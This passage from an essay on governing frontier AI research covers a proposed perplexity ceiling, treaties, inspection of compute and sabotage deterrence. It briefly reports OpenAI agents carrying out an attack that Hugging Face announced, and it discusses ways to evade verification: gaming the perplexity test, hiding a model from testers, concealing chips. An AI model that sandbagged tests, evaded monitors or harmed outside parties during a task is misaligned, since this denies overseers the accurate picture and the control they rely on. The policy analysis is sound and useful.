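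Under Amodei's fifth principle, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds but lack matching safeguards. Lifland thinks the government should have this power, but he would rather pace research by capping the computing power it uses. People will dispute whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the science of assessing risk is too immature to settle the argument. This seems a strong reason to use a cap in an agreement between rivals, because each side would suspect the other's regulator of leniency. Better software gradually loosens such a cap, but the parties could agree in advance to lower it on a schedule.

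Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Lifland believes that many years of slowdown are necessary and that the American lead over China is far shorter. If he is right, a purely American law can't gain enough time. The May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months supports this conclusion, since a few rounds of waiting could use up a lead of that size.

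Companies could also agree on limits among themselves, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to develop products more slowly might break it. In September, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work on public assurance, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. His claim is more plausible for sharing auditors or test methods than for a common ceiling on capability. Altman also said that pacing did not mean stopping, and the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic went on releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

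### A ceiling measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a level of capability that none of them would pass until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He would measure the level partly by perplexity.

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, a tester takes text that the model has not trained on and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that really did come next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

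L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity itself is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code. The middle column below assumes natural logarithms, which are standard.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at about this level |
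|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, though Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The last row is an extrapolation, not a proposed ceiling (Exame, 2026). Pachocki worries about that range because he thinks AI could produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, and he doubts monitoring would keep up.

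Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. Most benchmarks go out of date within a few years, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models. It works the same way whether people or machines did the research. Companies can also predict it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described forecasting that model's final score from much smaller training runs. A company could therefore know before a large run whether the result was likely to break the limit, whereas companies discover most dangerous abilities only after training.

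Comparing companies is harder because models divide text into tokens in different ways, and the score is an average per token. If one model's tokens average four bytes of text and it scores 0.8, an equally good model with three-byte tokens would score 0.6 and look far more advanced. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting the score per byte, which would remove this difference. Microsoft has published a directly comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. It could do so only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI gave it permission to use the test text. Scores per byte would still be affected by differences in training data, since a model trained on more code will predict code better without being more capable in general.

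A bigger weakness is that the score misses gains made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki concedes. thezvi points out that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's score, they would have stayed within the limit while building nearly everything that made AI agents useful. A ceiling would need a second measure for gains after pretraining, which would reopen the dispute about judgement.

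The score also has a floor, because no model can predict every token, and nobody knows where that floor is. Near it, each further improvement in the score corresponds to a larger gain in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps. Companies that wanted to stay above a certain score would have a reason to do badly on the test. A company could leave certain kinds of code out of its model's training data, so that the model scored worse but was otherwise as strong.

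PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. That is true, but it matters less for a ceiling, which would flag models that might have new abilities rather than certify good ones. The researchers' comment is also technical, so it leaves open whether Google would accept a limit. Anthropic might have legal trouble publishing its own scores so soon after its listing. thezvi notes that securities law makes new disclosures risky during the company's "quiet period", which lasts until December 14.

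Reuters found that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He also set no date. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept any cap.

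OpenAI's statement of November 30 broadened it. The company wants to require safeguards at each threshold and also to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. It argues that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. This is a much stronger commitment than a waiting period, because solving alignment would not be enough to remove the limit. But OpenAI has not proposed a first number here either.

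### Treaties and prohibitions

The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree on a slowdown. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as the one in the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The opening pause is a gamble of the kind *Racing to Ruin* describes, because it works only if China is also willing to stop.

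Lifland's other model for a deal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

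The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A limit on training alone would not last. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, then in four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. The research ban would address this directly, but governments would have to police what scientists study and publish, which many people would oppose even if they also feared superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

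The broadest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio both signed it. The statement sets no threshold, and inspectors can't look for superintelligence before someone has built it. To enforce the prohibition, a government would have to restrict something measurable, such as computing power or research automation, and would then face the same choices that arise in the narrower proposals.

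The leading companies seem to agree on one narrow limit. Amodei says it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. According to Exame, OpenAI said in September that full automation of AI research was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. But not every company shares this view. Conitzer mentions a start-up called Recursive, whose stated aim is "safe, self-improving superintelligence". An agreement among the largest companies would not bind it.

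### What inspectors would have to detect

Verification means checking that another party is keeping to an agreed limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could do this for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that the six together could eventually let states confirm compliance, but engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against someone determined to cheat.

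Limits on large training runs would be the easiest to check. A frontier run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, uses a lot of electricity and needs constant communication between machines. Few factories can make such chips, so inspectors could start by counting the chips. The table compares limits on training runs with other possible limits.

| Limit | What inspectors would have to detect | Main difficulty |
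|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Big groups of chips and how long they work together | Undeclared chips, or a run split between sites |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Which work is research | Research agents and customer services use the same chips |
| Waiting period | Whether a new model has worked on its successor | Exempt safety research can look much the same |
| Perplexity ceiling | Every advanced base model and its true score | A company could keep its best model away from the test |
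| Ban on dangerous research | What people and agents are studying | An idea leaves almost no physical trace |

Software research is difficult to observe because it doesn't need one large, continuous run. Agents can propose methods and write code on the same chips used to answer customers' questions, and a monitor can't tell the two apart by measuring electricity use. The monitor would have to examine the work itself, which would expose trade secrets and private conversations. A device could instead record a random sample of a data centre's work. A secure machine that both sides had inspected would then rerun the sample and report only whether it matched what the company had declared.

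Even a small amount of hidden computing power might matter. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If a company of that size hid 1% of its chips, it could run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers with those chips. An inspection system that accounted for 99% of all chips could therefore still miss a very large research programme.

How bad this is depends on whether researchers can do without large experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle. If labour and computing power are strong substitutes, a hidden loop could make rapid progress on a few machines. If they are complements, the 200,000 researchers would mostly be waiting for chips, and a cheat would need a facility large enough to find. Verification would therefore work worst in the most worrying case, an explosion driven by software alone.

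Whistleblower programmes and interviews can reveal what sensors miss, because somebody usually knows what the research is for. A new training method may fit into a few lines of code, but the engineers who worked on it could tell an inspector about it. Automation will leave fewer such people, so states would benefit from setting up these programmes and interviews while companies still employ many who understand the work.

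Inspectors who could see into every large data centre would have a great deal of power, and a government could use the same system to steal trade secrets or watch its own citizens. Baker and colleagues want safeguards against such abuse. These will make inspections slower or less complete, so the parties would have to decide how much cheating they could tolerate.

### Threats instead of inspections

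States that can't agree on inspections might still restrain each other by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the major powers are already moving towards "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the worst case bomb the data centres. Fear of this response would deter states from trying.

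In Conitzer's first game, this threat would change the payoff to a party that starts alone. At r = 3/4, that party gains 1/4. If sabotage worked half the time and only cancelled the project, the party would still expect to gain 1/8, so it would go ahead. To deter anyone, the attack would have to do further damage, such as destroying the target's data centres, so the most effective threats are also the most likely to lead to war.

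Peter Wildeford contrasts this standoff with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation is almost certain, but no clear event marks a bid for AI dominance, rivals may not see it coming, and sabotage might only delay it. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may miss the signs of such a bid and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project.

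An automated research loop makes both problems worse, because it can speed up without a new building or an unusually large training run. Deterrence depends on the same observations as a treaty but provides no right to inspect. It may still discourage the most visible projects, such as a giant data centre that a government has openly dedicated to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues can also fairly reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But deterrence looks considerably weaker than even a partial inspection system as a way to hold rivals to a limit on research automation.

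The victim of an attack could also blame the wrong party. In July, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the attack for American sabotage and retaliated before anyone learned the real cause.

### Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to address that problem. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. The channel requires no limits or inspections, so either side can support it while continuing to race.

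Neither government has accepted a limit on its companies. On September 29, the day he signed the White House accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. A few days earlier, he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". One argument for his position is that a country that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei shares some of this concern, which is why he wants to coordinate with China on safety and keep restricting its access to chips. The restrictions lengthen the American lead, which leaves more time for caution, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that any limit the United States proposes is meant to keep China behind.

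Another argument for continuing is the need for defensive systems against other AI. In September, Pachocki called this the strongest argument he could see for quickly training much smarter models (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that it must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. A treaty could exempt defensive work, but the exemption would be hard to police because a model that finds security flaws in order to repair them can also exploit them.

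Since Conitzer's game depends on what each side believes about r, the dialogue could be useful before anyone agrees to a limit. American and Chinese scientists could compare what they know about escapes, failed monitors and the speed of their research, and leaders who came to think that r was above 1 would be easier to persuade to hold back. The governments could also test monitoring devices together on a small data centre that neither cares much about. This wouldn't commit them to anything, and it would show whether the devices worked while there was still time to fix them.
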